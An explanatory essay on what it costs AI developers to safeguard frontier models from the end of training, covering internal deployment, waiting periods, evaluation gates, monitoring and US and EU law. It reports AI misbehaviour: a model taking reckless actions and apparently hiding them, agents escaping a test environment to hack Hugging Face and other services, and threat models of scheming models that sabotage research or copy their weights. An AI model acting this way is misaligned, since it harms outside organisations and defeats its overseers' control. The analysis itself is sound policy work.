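# What It Costs an AI Developer to Safeguard a Model from the End of Training

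## What it means to safeguard a model from the end of training

Safeguarding a model from the end of training means testing it and adding protections against misuse when a version is first ready for use, before anyone has decided whether to release it. In early safety practice, developers mostly did this work shortly before public release. But companies that build large AI models usually use them internally for a few weeks to several months before offering them to anyone else. During that time, the company's engineers and researchers, and a growing number of its automated systems, use a model that customers and regulators may not know exists.

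A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a limit on who may use it, a system that monitors it, or a test it must pass before use. Some researchers, lawmakers and companies want safeguards in place as soon as a developer starts using a model internally. Much of the dispute is over the burden this would place on developers, because they use each new model to help build the next one.

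### From training to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some. The developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, during training. It may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards and tries to comply with any request.

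Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, is a good example because the company published the dates in the model's system card, the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a major model. According to Anthropic, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. On 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, the company made an early version widely available to its staff. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

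Outsiders can't easily tell whether six weeks is typical. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put the internal period of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months and think such periods have since become shorter. Their example of a shorter period is GPT-5, which outsiders tested for safety for three weeks. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, three weeks is how long one outside evaluator had access, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer.

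A model's training usually has no single end date. The version that Anthropic's staff received in February was the first of several, and nearly all the test results in the system card come from the final snapshot. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company can keep adjusting an internal model indefinitely, since no customers depend on a stable version. So a rule triggered by the end of training may apply several times before one release, and somebody has to decide how much a snapshot must change to count as new.

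### What staff do with an unreleased model

Much of the work is programming. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. The models also help with research by designing experiments, writing the code for them and analysing the results. For this, a company may give an internal model permissions that no customer's chatbot has, allowing it to read the private codebase, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for "a true automated AI researcher".

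Some of this work also helps the developer examine the model. Dogfooding means that a company uses its own unreleased product in daily work, partly to find its faults. Anthropic counted staff reports of Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses as evidence of what the model could do, but warned that such reports are subjective and may be unreliable. Meanwhile, Anthropic ran its own formal evaluations and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. Some of these tests use the helpful-only version, because testers learn little about whether a model knows the answer to a dangerous question if it refuses to respond.

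The more staff trust a model, the more freely they use it. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had seemed so reliable in early use that staff came to rely on it broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had. Its failures were rare, but some were alarming. It took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in a few cases earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so.

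### Why start before release

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the first full argument for putting safeguards in place earlier. METR compared AI with ordinary products. Car makers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before they sell anything, which makes sense because the danger is mainly to the customer. Testing before release would make sense for AI too if the danger came only from malicious users or mass adoption, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

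METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves might steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Employees might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it, by sabotaging research, copying its own weights off the company's computers, or recruiting human supporters. A test just before release comes too late for anything that happens during the months of internal use, and METR thought the model could start pursuing such goals even during training.

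A company can end the other two dangers by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft remains because the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before they built anything more powerful. It also wanted them to forecast what future models would be able to do, monitor internal use, and publish their policies, with stronger protection for whistleblowers. "At a minimum", it wrote, labs should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It considered testing before release necessary but insufficient.

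Three months later Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published a much longer treatment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper defined internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". It distinguished internal deployment by the privileged access that people and AI systems inside the company have to the model, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would face, and by the company's use of the model for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

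Their main worry came from that second feature. If a model were scheming, meaning that it covertly pursued goals its developers did not share, and the company unknowingly used it to work on the next model, it could gather resources and influence its successors unnoticed. In their other scenario, which does not require scheming, a company that uses AI to speed up its own research might secretly pull far ahead of everyone else and gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They also expected the incentive to keep the best models in-house to grow, so some models might never be released, and a safeguard tied to release would never apply to them.

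Their recommendations were more detailed than METR's. They recommended that, before internal use begins, a company test the model for scheming, test its own ability to control a scheming model, and give selected staff and government agencies a system card. The company should also set tiers of access according to need, create two bodies to oversee internal use, one of them a board, and draw up emergency plans with governments. They acknowledged that they had little evidence about actual practice, and they found no public information showing whether companies were applying internal models with minimal or heavy scrutiny.

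Mythos Preview has since provided some evidence for METR's argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier, internal versions of the model. It also notes that the most worrying behaviour came to light only in monitored internal use, after the initial review. A safeguard that simply prevents internal use would therefore also prevent the company from learning about some of the dangers. Anthropic judged that, overall, the risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers did not intend, was very low but higher than for its earlier models.

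Theft by outsiders is a weaker reason to safeguard a model from the end of training. Delaney and colleagues observe that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. They concentrate on rogue employees and misbehaviour by the model. Both are more serious inside the company, where the model is usually more capable than any on sale and is close to the code, the training systems and the weights.

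### Kinds of safeguard

The proposals differ a good deal in how much work they would hold up.

A usage rule lets work continue but limits who may use a model and for what purposes, and sets what records they must keep. Stix and colleagues, for example, proposed tiers of access.

An evaluation gate blocks use until tests are finished and someone approves the results. METR's minimum, testing before widespread internal use, is one such gate. The length of the delay depends on how long the tests take and on their results.

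A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which nobody may use the model for certain stated purposes. It ends on a set date, regardless of what the company has learned by then. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

Continuous monitoring lasts as long as the model is in use. People or other AI systems check what the model does, and can step in or investigate when something looks wrong. Monitoring need not delay the start of use, but it takes computing power and staff time throughout.

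A company can combine these and apply them to some uses and not others. For example, it might let engineers use a new model to write ordinary code under monitoring, but use a gate to keep it away from the training of its successor.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers do not have to publish the report required for a new model until they release it.

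Other duties begin earlier. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its policy for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, manages risks from internal use (including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight), and reviews its risk assessments and protections before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

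New York's RAISE Act has much the same text on these points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is somewhat stricter about reporting than California's law. Under the New York State Senate's published text, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration for developers is already open, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has passed a similar law.

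Neither the California nor the New York law specifies how good the safeguards must be. Delaney and colleagues note that there is no minimum standard for the plan a company must write and follow, and Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". A developer whose framework allows internal use on the day a snapshot is ready could comply, provided it describes its approach honestly. California left out a minimum standard deliberately. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, partly to give later policy something to build on.

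The European Union's rules are more specific in places and less clear in scope. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules behind it became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will follow in 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Delaney and colleagues read the Code as arguably covering internal use, since its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Companies that sign it must tell the EU's AI Office how a model has helped develop or test other models, and must guard against insiders and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. ASIS International lists the steps on insiders: background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights, training to spot insider threats, isolated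 environments for models, and checks of training data for tampering. But the detailed report on a particular model is due when the developer puts that model on the market, as Kwon and Casper point out. For a model used only inside the company, the main document is the company's general framework.

For internal use, these laws mainly require plans and reports. The developer still largely decides whether to delay using a new model, and for how long.

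### The question of cost

If a new model would speed up its developer's research, safeguarding it from the end of training means that research goes more slowly than it could for every week that staff cannot use the model, or can use it only with restrictions. A rival without such restrictions might use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

Some people think that safeguarding a model from the end of training places a large burden on the developer, because new models now do so much of the research that holding them back slows all of the developer's work and gives an advantage to whichever company is least careful. Others think the burden is small, because most safeguards let work continue and a sensible company would adopt many of them anyway to protect its own systems and secrets. Still others accept that early safeguards would slow AI development but see this as a benefit, since it would give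 safety research and public institutions more time to prepare.

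## The case that early safeguards slow research badly

AI companies have published little about how much early safeguards would burden them, so anyone who wants the strongest version of this case has to piece it together from the companies' accounts of how they use new models and from advocates of stricter safeguards who have considered where these would hinder work. A few points rest only on how companies behave.

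The companies' secrecy suggests that they think small advantages in research matter a great deal. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But it removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

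### How a lead can feed itself

Stix and colleagues explain why research delays might matter. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. Once a model can do part of their job, research speeds up, and the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the job. A company that now has hundreds of researchers might end up with the equivalent of tens of millions. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic, because the leading company is best placed to extend its lead.

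Suppose two companies follow the same path a month apart. As research accelerates, each month contains more progress, so the gap in ability widens even though the gap in time stays at a month. The gap in time widens too only if the leader has something its rival can't get, such as a model that nobody outside the company can use. Once the company releases the model, rivals can use it for their own research or train their models on its output. The leader therefore gains most during the weeks of internal use, and an early safeguard would restrict the model's use in those weeks.

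Stix and colleagues meant this as a warning about secret concentrations of power, and in April 2025 it was mostly a prediction. But if a company believes the prediction, it has a strong reason to resist delay. A company that cares about safety may also resist because losing its lead could mean losing influence over other companies' safety. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can push its rivals towards responsible practices more strongly than a trailing one can, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei nevertheless supports waiting periods.

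### Going without the newest model

Early safeguards slow research most directly by making staff work with a worse model. A block on internal use begins the day a new model is ready, just as the gap between the company's best model and the one its staff are using suddenly widens.

The loss depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a block of *d* days sets research back by *d* × (1 − 1/*k*) days at the new pace. A 14-day block sets it back by seven days if the new model doubles the pace, and by about a day and a quarter if the new model adds only 10%.

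Companies make this case mostly through what they do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the 24-hour review before wide internal use as the company's first, so staff received earlier models without one. This is only weak evidence that waiting slows research badly, since a company may also skip the wait because it doesn't expect the model to do harm.

Lighter safeguards can slow work too. Stix and colleagues observe that safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and they expect this to create pressure for weaker safeguards inside the company. Extra permissions let an internal model take on harder tasks, which gives the company a competitive advantage, but they also make the model harder to oversee. Stix and colleagues also expect AI to write code faster than engineers can comfortably review it. If so, requiring a person to approve every change would slow the model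 to the reviewer's pace.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reply in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In the formula, this means *k* is close to 1. Their argument works well for the usual small improvements but less well for a large jump, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a bigger jump than most of its earlier releases.

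### Faults that staff find by working

A block also delays repairs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks. The model then behaved as intended for longer. OpenAI found that better results on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in real use.

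Each step in that process depends on somebody using the model for real work. If use starts two weeks later, fault reports also start two weeks later, and a repair may miss the next snapshot. The delay affects repairs to ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones, so a block can both delay the next model and make it worse.

A rule can avoid much of this by restricting only what the model is used for. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period bars only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models (quoted in full in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Engineers can still use the new model for other work and report what goes wrong. Some work is hard to classify, though, because a repair that makes the next snapshot more reliable also makes it more capable.

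The forum contributor annawang (2026) proposes a much stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A company could use a new snapshot only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. It could keep training the snapshot during that time, so development would not stop. But the trainers would have no reports from daily work to guide them, which is what defenders of dogfooding worry about losing.

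### Paying for the same gate many times

The first two costs may recur for the same model, because staff may want to use each new snapshot. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a METR chart that shows several Anthropic snapshots in wide internal use between late February and late September 2026. If each snapshot needed clearance, a short wait could become a permanent part of the company's work.

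A 10-day gate delays staff's access to each new snapshot by ten days, but they can continue their research with the previous one. If a usable snapshot appears every 40 days, staff spend a quarter of their time on an older model while a better one is being tested. If one appears every ten days, they are always one snapshot behind.

The problem is worse when clearance takes work as well as time. The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluation methods. If snapshots arrive monthly, a team that repeats every test on each snapshot will finish one just as the next arrives. If they arrive faster, the queue grows until the company skips tests, hires more testers or makes fewer snapshots.

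The obvious solution is to require full clearance only after a large jump in capability. Amodei's proposal for legislation does this by applying the waiting period to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Most snapshots would presumably pass without a wait. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants longer waits. The group's own model assumes that the rule would cover every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

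In annawang's version, the rule covers a family of snapshots once any member is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It also sets a minimum capability, so weak models never qualify. Every snapshot in a covered family has to wait. The waits can overlap, which prevents a queue, but staff would always be behind the newest snapshot by the length of the wait. The repeated delay therefore disappears only if small updates to a model that has already completed its wait are exempt.

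### Engineers and computers

Testing a model takes people and computing power that could otherwise go into building the next one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological dangers on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version. It also arranged trials in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. After its pause, OpenAI had to write tests, retrain its model, and build a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. Some of the engineers skilled enough to do this work could instead be improving the company's training systems.

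The argument against early safeguards is inferred from how much work the two companies did. Neither company makes that argument itself or says how much research the work displaced. The argument is more convincing against a rule that adds tests than against one that requires a company to run its planned pre-release tests earlier.

Anthropic's practice also suggests a way to limit the delay. Because the expert trials take longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, then compared the snapshot's automated test results with the final model's to check that the two had similar dangerous capabilities. This fits METR's call for earlier testing, and doing most of the slow work during training leaves relatively little for the end. But the comparison may miss a new ability that the automated tests don't measure.

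### Dangers that appear only in use

An early block can also work against safety by delaying the discovery of dangers, as the Mythos Preview incidents suggested. OpenAI wrote after its experience with the long-running model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

After using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic similarly reported oversights in its safety work that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and of placing too much trust in monitoring of a model's reasoning. It found these problems late in its evaluation process.

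The argument is stronger for rare failures. If a model takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, fifty testers who each give it 20 tasks a day would expect to wait ten days to see it. Two thousand employees working at the same rate would expect to see it within a few hours, but they would also be exposing the company's real systems to the action.

The OpenAI case supports unrestricted use less than it may seem to, because access was limited and monitored from the start. OpenAI credits those limits with allowing it to find the problems and pause. OpenAI is defending a usage rule with monitoring, which is itself an early safeguard. Its experience would be harder to reconcile with an evaluation gate that forbids all use until testing ends.

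The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company restored access without having published a standard for doing so. OpenAI had replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards in place, and judged the failures that the safeguards still missed to be minor. The post is concerned with safety, but the missing standard also makes research harder to plan, because researchers can plan around a wait of known length much more easily than around one that ends when managers feel satisfied.

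Others accept that using a model teaches developers things that tests don't, but ask why the first use should be AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a staff note from the AI Futures Project, grants that internal use may help a company judge whether its model is aligned, but favors observing the model first in lower-stakes settings. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a company could use a model to build its successor. Developers would then learn from public use while the research waited. This answers the worry about lost safety knowledge fairly well for models that are safe enough to release, but public use of a model as skilled at cyberattack as Mythos Preview is itself dangerous.

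### Gaming the end of training

A rule may also place these burdens more heavily on honest companies than on less scrupulous rivals, because a company can influence when training counts as finished. Anthropic's waiting period runs for 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Read literally, this does not cover a model that is still in training. A company under a similar rule could call a usable model unfinished, give it to its researchers and keep adjusting it for months. Or it could declare training complete early, so that the 14 days would run out before the useful version was ready.

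A company could also get around a threshold for large jumps by taking many steps, each too small to trigger the rule. The passage from Amodei that Lifland quotes does not specify which earlier model to compare a new one with. The proposal by annawang closes this gap by comparing each snapshot with the last model to complete its wait, so small steps add up until one crosses the threshold. It also includes a penalty for a developer that wrongly claims its model is exempt.

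annawang would have the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The wait would begin when the auditor received it, whether or not the company called the model finished, and nobody could use that snapshot for ordinary work until the wait was over. annawang also considers a tougher rule that would halt training of the next snapshot during the wait, but rejects it partly because developers would have a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing, and because research ideas would pile up during the halt and produce a bigger jump afterwards.

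*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) offers a different definition. For AI research, a company could use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, or only models no more capable than those it had trained that many months earlier. The second version is hard to evade by calling a model "unfinished", since a model with new abilities would still be too capable to use. But it requires a reliable measure of capability, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored too high on many of the company's most objective tests for them to be informative. Anthropic had to rely more on trends and staff impressions, which leave plenty of room for a company to reach the judgement that suits it.

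Even at an honest company, safeguards that start at the end of training could come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that arose well before there was a final snapshot to test. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. The evaluators could then see who was using a model, which would make it harder for a company to pass off a working model as unfinished.

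## The case that the cost is small or would be paid anyway

While a developer holds back a new model, its staff continue their research with the previous one, and its testers do work that a release would eventually have required. With good preparation the wait can be short, and it may prevent an accident that would have caused far more delay. People with quite different aims have made parts of this case, including METR, which wants earlier testing, and a writer who thinks slower development would lead to advanced AI sooner.

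### Working with the previous model

Gould and Bostock's point that staff fall back on the best model already in use is easy to underrate, because people usually measure AI's contribution to research against having no AI at all. Suppose research goes 3 times as fast with the previous model as with none, and 3.3 times as fast with the new one. A 14-day block on the new model then sets research back by about a day and a quarter, because staff still have the previous model. Measuring against unaided staff would make the loss seem like almost ten days. Waiting two weeks for the next model can therefore delay a company's research only slightly, even if AI has transformed that research.

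The average can be misleading when the new model can do something that the old one can't. The long-running model that OpenAI's staff tried out in 2026 had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI reports that earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they hit an obstacle. A project that only the new model can complete stops during a block. Managers can limit the damage by doing other work first, unless all of that work depends on the stalled project.

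OpenAI mentioned no lost research when it described withdrawing that model from its staff. This is consistent with a small loss, but few people had access to the model, and the company was mainly explaining its safety work.

### Tests that a release would require anyway

As METR accepts, a powerful model needs testing before release, so a company that plans to release one will need the testers and computing power anyway. A company might use a model internally for six weeks before release and need three weeks for its tests. If it starts testing on the first day instead of halfway through, it runs the same tests at the same cost three weeks sooner, and has three more weeks to fix whatever they find.

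This is a better response to the worry about diverted engineers and computers than to the worry about delay. If staff can use the model under a usage rule while the tests run, the company loses very little. If an evaluation gate keeps the model from staff until the tests finish, they go three weeks without it, and the loss again depends on how much better it is than the old model.

The saving disappears if the company never releases the model, because it would not have had to do the safeguarding work later anyway. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best models in-house, which would make this more common. Some of the work may still be reusable. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and it expects the experience to shape future releases.

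Testing snapshots causes a similar problem. If a company fully tests five snapshots and releases only the fifth, four of the five rounds are an extra cost, because it would have tested the released model anyway. Further training can also make an old result unreliable, so the company may have to repeat a test on a model it has already cleared. This is fairly cheap for an automated test but not for a trial that needs weeks of experts' time.

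The tests may also differ. Before a release, a company mainly wants to know what customers could do with the model while its usual protections are on. Before internal use, it also needs to know what the model might do with access to private code and training systems, and whether it would sabotage research if it had the chance. Early safeguards would add a good deal of work for a company that took only the first question seriously.

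### Starting before training ends

A gate can be shorter than the combined length of its tests. Suppose a company has three tests that take 5, 10 and 15 days. They take 30 days one after another, but only 15 if separate teams run them at the same time. If the two slower tests can run on an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic's expert trials did for Mythos Preview, the final model needs only the five-day test and a quick check that it is similar to the snapshot. The company's researchers would then wait less than a week, though it would need more testers at once.

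The forecasts METR asked for could shorten the wait further. METR pointed to research on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict how performance improves as developers use more resources. While a model is still in training, engineers with a good enough forecast could build the isolation and monitoring it will need.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyberattack abilities, the highest level in its safety framework, and it then required its strictest security for all work with the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Much of that research might have been able to continue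 if the company had prepared those systems a few months earlier.

Preparation works less well when a new model fails in new ways. OpenAI's earlier models mostly gave up when they ran into a restriction, but its long-running model often kept trying. Tests designed around the earlier models would have checked for the wrong behavior. OpenAI also concluded that tests are most useful when they last as long as the tasks in real use. Testing a week-long task takes a week however many testers the company hires, so the shortest possible testing period will get longer as models take on longer tasks.

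### What the Hugging Face incident cost

A company that saves time by skipping safeguards may lose that time later. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, escaped a controlled test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI had a chance to stop the Hugging Face breach by halting a test, which would have delayed one evaluation. About a month before a monitoring tool raised the alarm, one of the company's teams had noticed agents going online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when the alarm came on 27 June, the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. But that chance is clear only in hindsight, and a company that stopped work at every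 alert would lose time to false alarms.

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time on the investigation, mostly to search more than 7 billion logs with its own models. That is equivalent to about 6,000 chips running continuously for three weeks. Three infrastructure experts valued the computing at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, chose about $7 million as a safe estimate. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, since it could have taken the processors from its research budget, which would have left less computing for research.

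The estimate soon looked low. Kitson (2026) reported in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on a wider investigation of intrusions by its agents. A month at that rate comes to about $15 million, the top of the August range. OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations by then, though it said a warning didn't necessarily mean its agents had got in. Late discovery added to the work. Agents had reached non-public data on an Australian state government's website in June, and the volume of records delayed the company's report of it for months.

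The interruption to research probably cost OpenAI more than the investigation did. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could resume. Some needed further changes first. In mid-August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the delays.

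An emergency stop of this kind is harder to work around than a planned gate, which holds back one new model while staff keep using the previous one. OpenAI's stop covered frontier models as a class and a whole type of work, so staff could not have resumed the work by going back one model.

Still, the incident did not cause all of this cost. Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company's framework had already committed it to pause development once a model reached the critical level, so it might have had to pause anyway because of Astra, which had no part in the attack. Some of the expense was also for ordinary security improvements, which OpenAI would have had to pay for earlier if it had acted earlier. The only costs clearly added by the incident are those of the investigation, the warnings to other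 organisations and the disruption of an unplanned stop.

Anthropic's case is similar. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Because that began months before anyone reported the incidents, it is better treated as evidence that a leading company will pay for a lot of security anyway than as a cost of the incidents. It also suggests that paying for security doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid incidents.

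### Whether earlier safeguards would have helped

The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so a rule that took effect only at the end of training might not have prevented it. An evaluation gate might not have either, because such a gate still allows internal tests.

The testing lacked protection around it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that constant checks on agents' logs were "101 of agent monitoring". If so, any careful company would accept the cost of monitoring, although OpenAI's estimate that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work is not trivial. The incident therefore supports isolation and monitoring from early in development much more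 than a wait at the end.

Better forecasting might have helped somewhat. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI had expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking skill. Barry was writing after the event, and knowing that a model could do something doesn't mean knowing that it would. But a developer that expects a model to have the ability can secure its test environment without waiting to learn whether the model is inclined to use it.

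A safeguard saves time overall if it prevents accidents often enough. Suppose an accident halts half of a company's research for two weeks, which sets the company back seven days. A 14-day gate on a model that is 10% better than the last sets it back about a day and a quarter. The gate makes up that time if it prevents one accident for every five or six models. If the new model doubles the pace of research, the gate sets the company back seven days and would have to prevent an accident with every model to break even. So the argument from accidents is strongest for light safeguards and modest improvements, where little time is lost anyway.

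### Whether smoother development is faster

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, makes the broader claim that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a popular military saying, which means that people in a hurry make mistakes and then lose time fixing them. Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly, so if Rao is right, they should want developers to pace themselves.

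Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 provide some evidence for this. OpenAI paused the long-running model early, and several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious attempt by the model to get around the new safeguards. The company had made the first safeguards deliberately conservative and was adjusting them to interrupt work less often, so the burden was falling with practice. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company was still sorting through the consequences in October.

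The comparison favours Rao, but it involves only two episodes at one company, and they differed in seriousness and in how staff handled them. Neither shows that OpenAI reached its next model sooner than it would have by taking more risks. Accidents also get more attention than near misses. A company that skips a safeguard without causing an accident saves time and has little reason to report it.

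Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies' calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that slowing down would also benefit them commercially by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advances in their models create. An overhang is, roughly, capability that has outpaced everything around it. Reducing overhangs would offset some of the cost of waiting, provided that competitors wait too.

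## The case that the delay is worth having

People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe see lost research time as a benefit, even though it sets back a company that wants its next model soon. They want a developer to keep a new model away from research partly so that the next one arrives later.

Amodei (2026) took this position in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, having become convinced over the previous few months that spending more on preventing harm was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, argues more generally in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on being able to build new capabilities safely, judge how risky they are, and hold back when necessary.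 A company that can't hold back might know that its next model is too dangerous and build it anyway.

On this view, a waiting period helps everyone else roughly as much as it sets the developer back. If a block delays research by a week, safety researchers and governments get an extra week to prepare. If the new model is barely better than the old one, both effects are small. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, counts this as an advantage, because such a rule has its largest effect if AI progress becomes very fast, which is when the group thinks delay is most needed. People who doubt that progress will become that fast may accept the rule because they expect to lose little by it.

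### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November proposal is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data or to make chips calculate more efficiently. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it.

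Drawing a line between these extremes by type of work is hard, because much of the programming is the same. Amodei draws it by the age of the model. The law would set a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones to improve later models. Older models could go on doing the same work.

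The delay limits how fast AI models can improve themselves, because every round of self-improvement has to include it. With a 90-day delay, four rounds in which each new model helps build the next would include 360 days of waiting, however fast the models worked. The developer wouldn't lose all of that time, since its staff could keep working on the next model with the help of older ones.

The same proposal has other safeguards that begin before release. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

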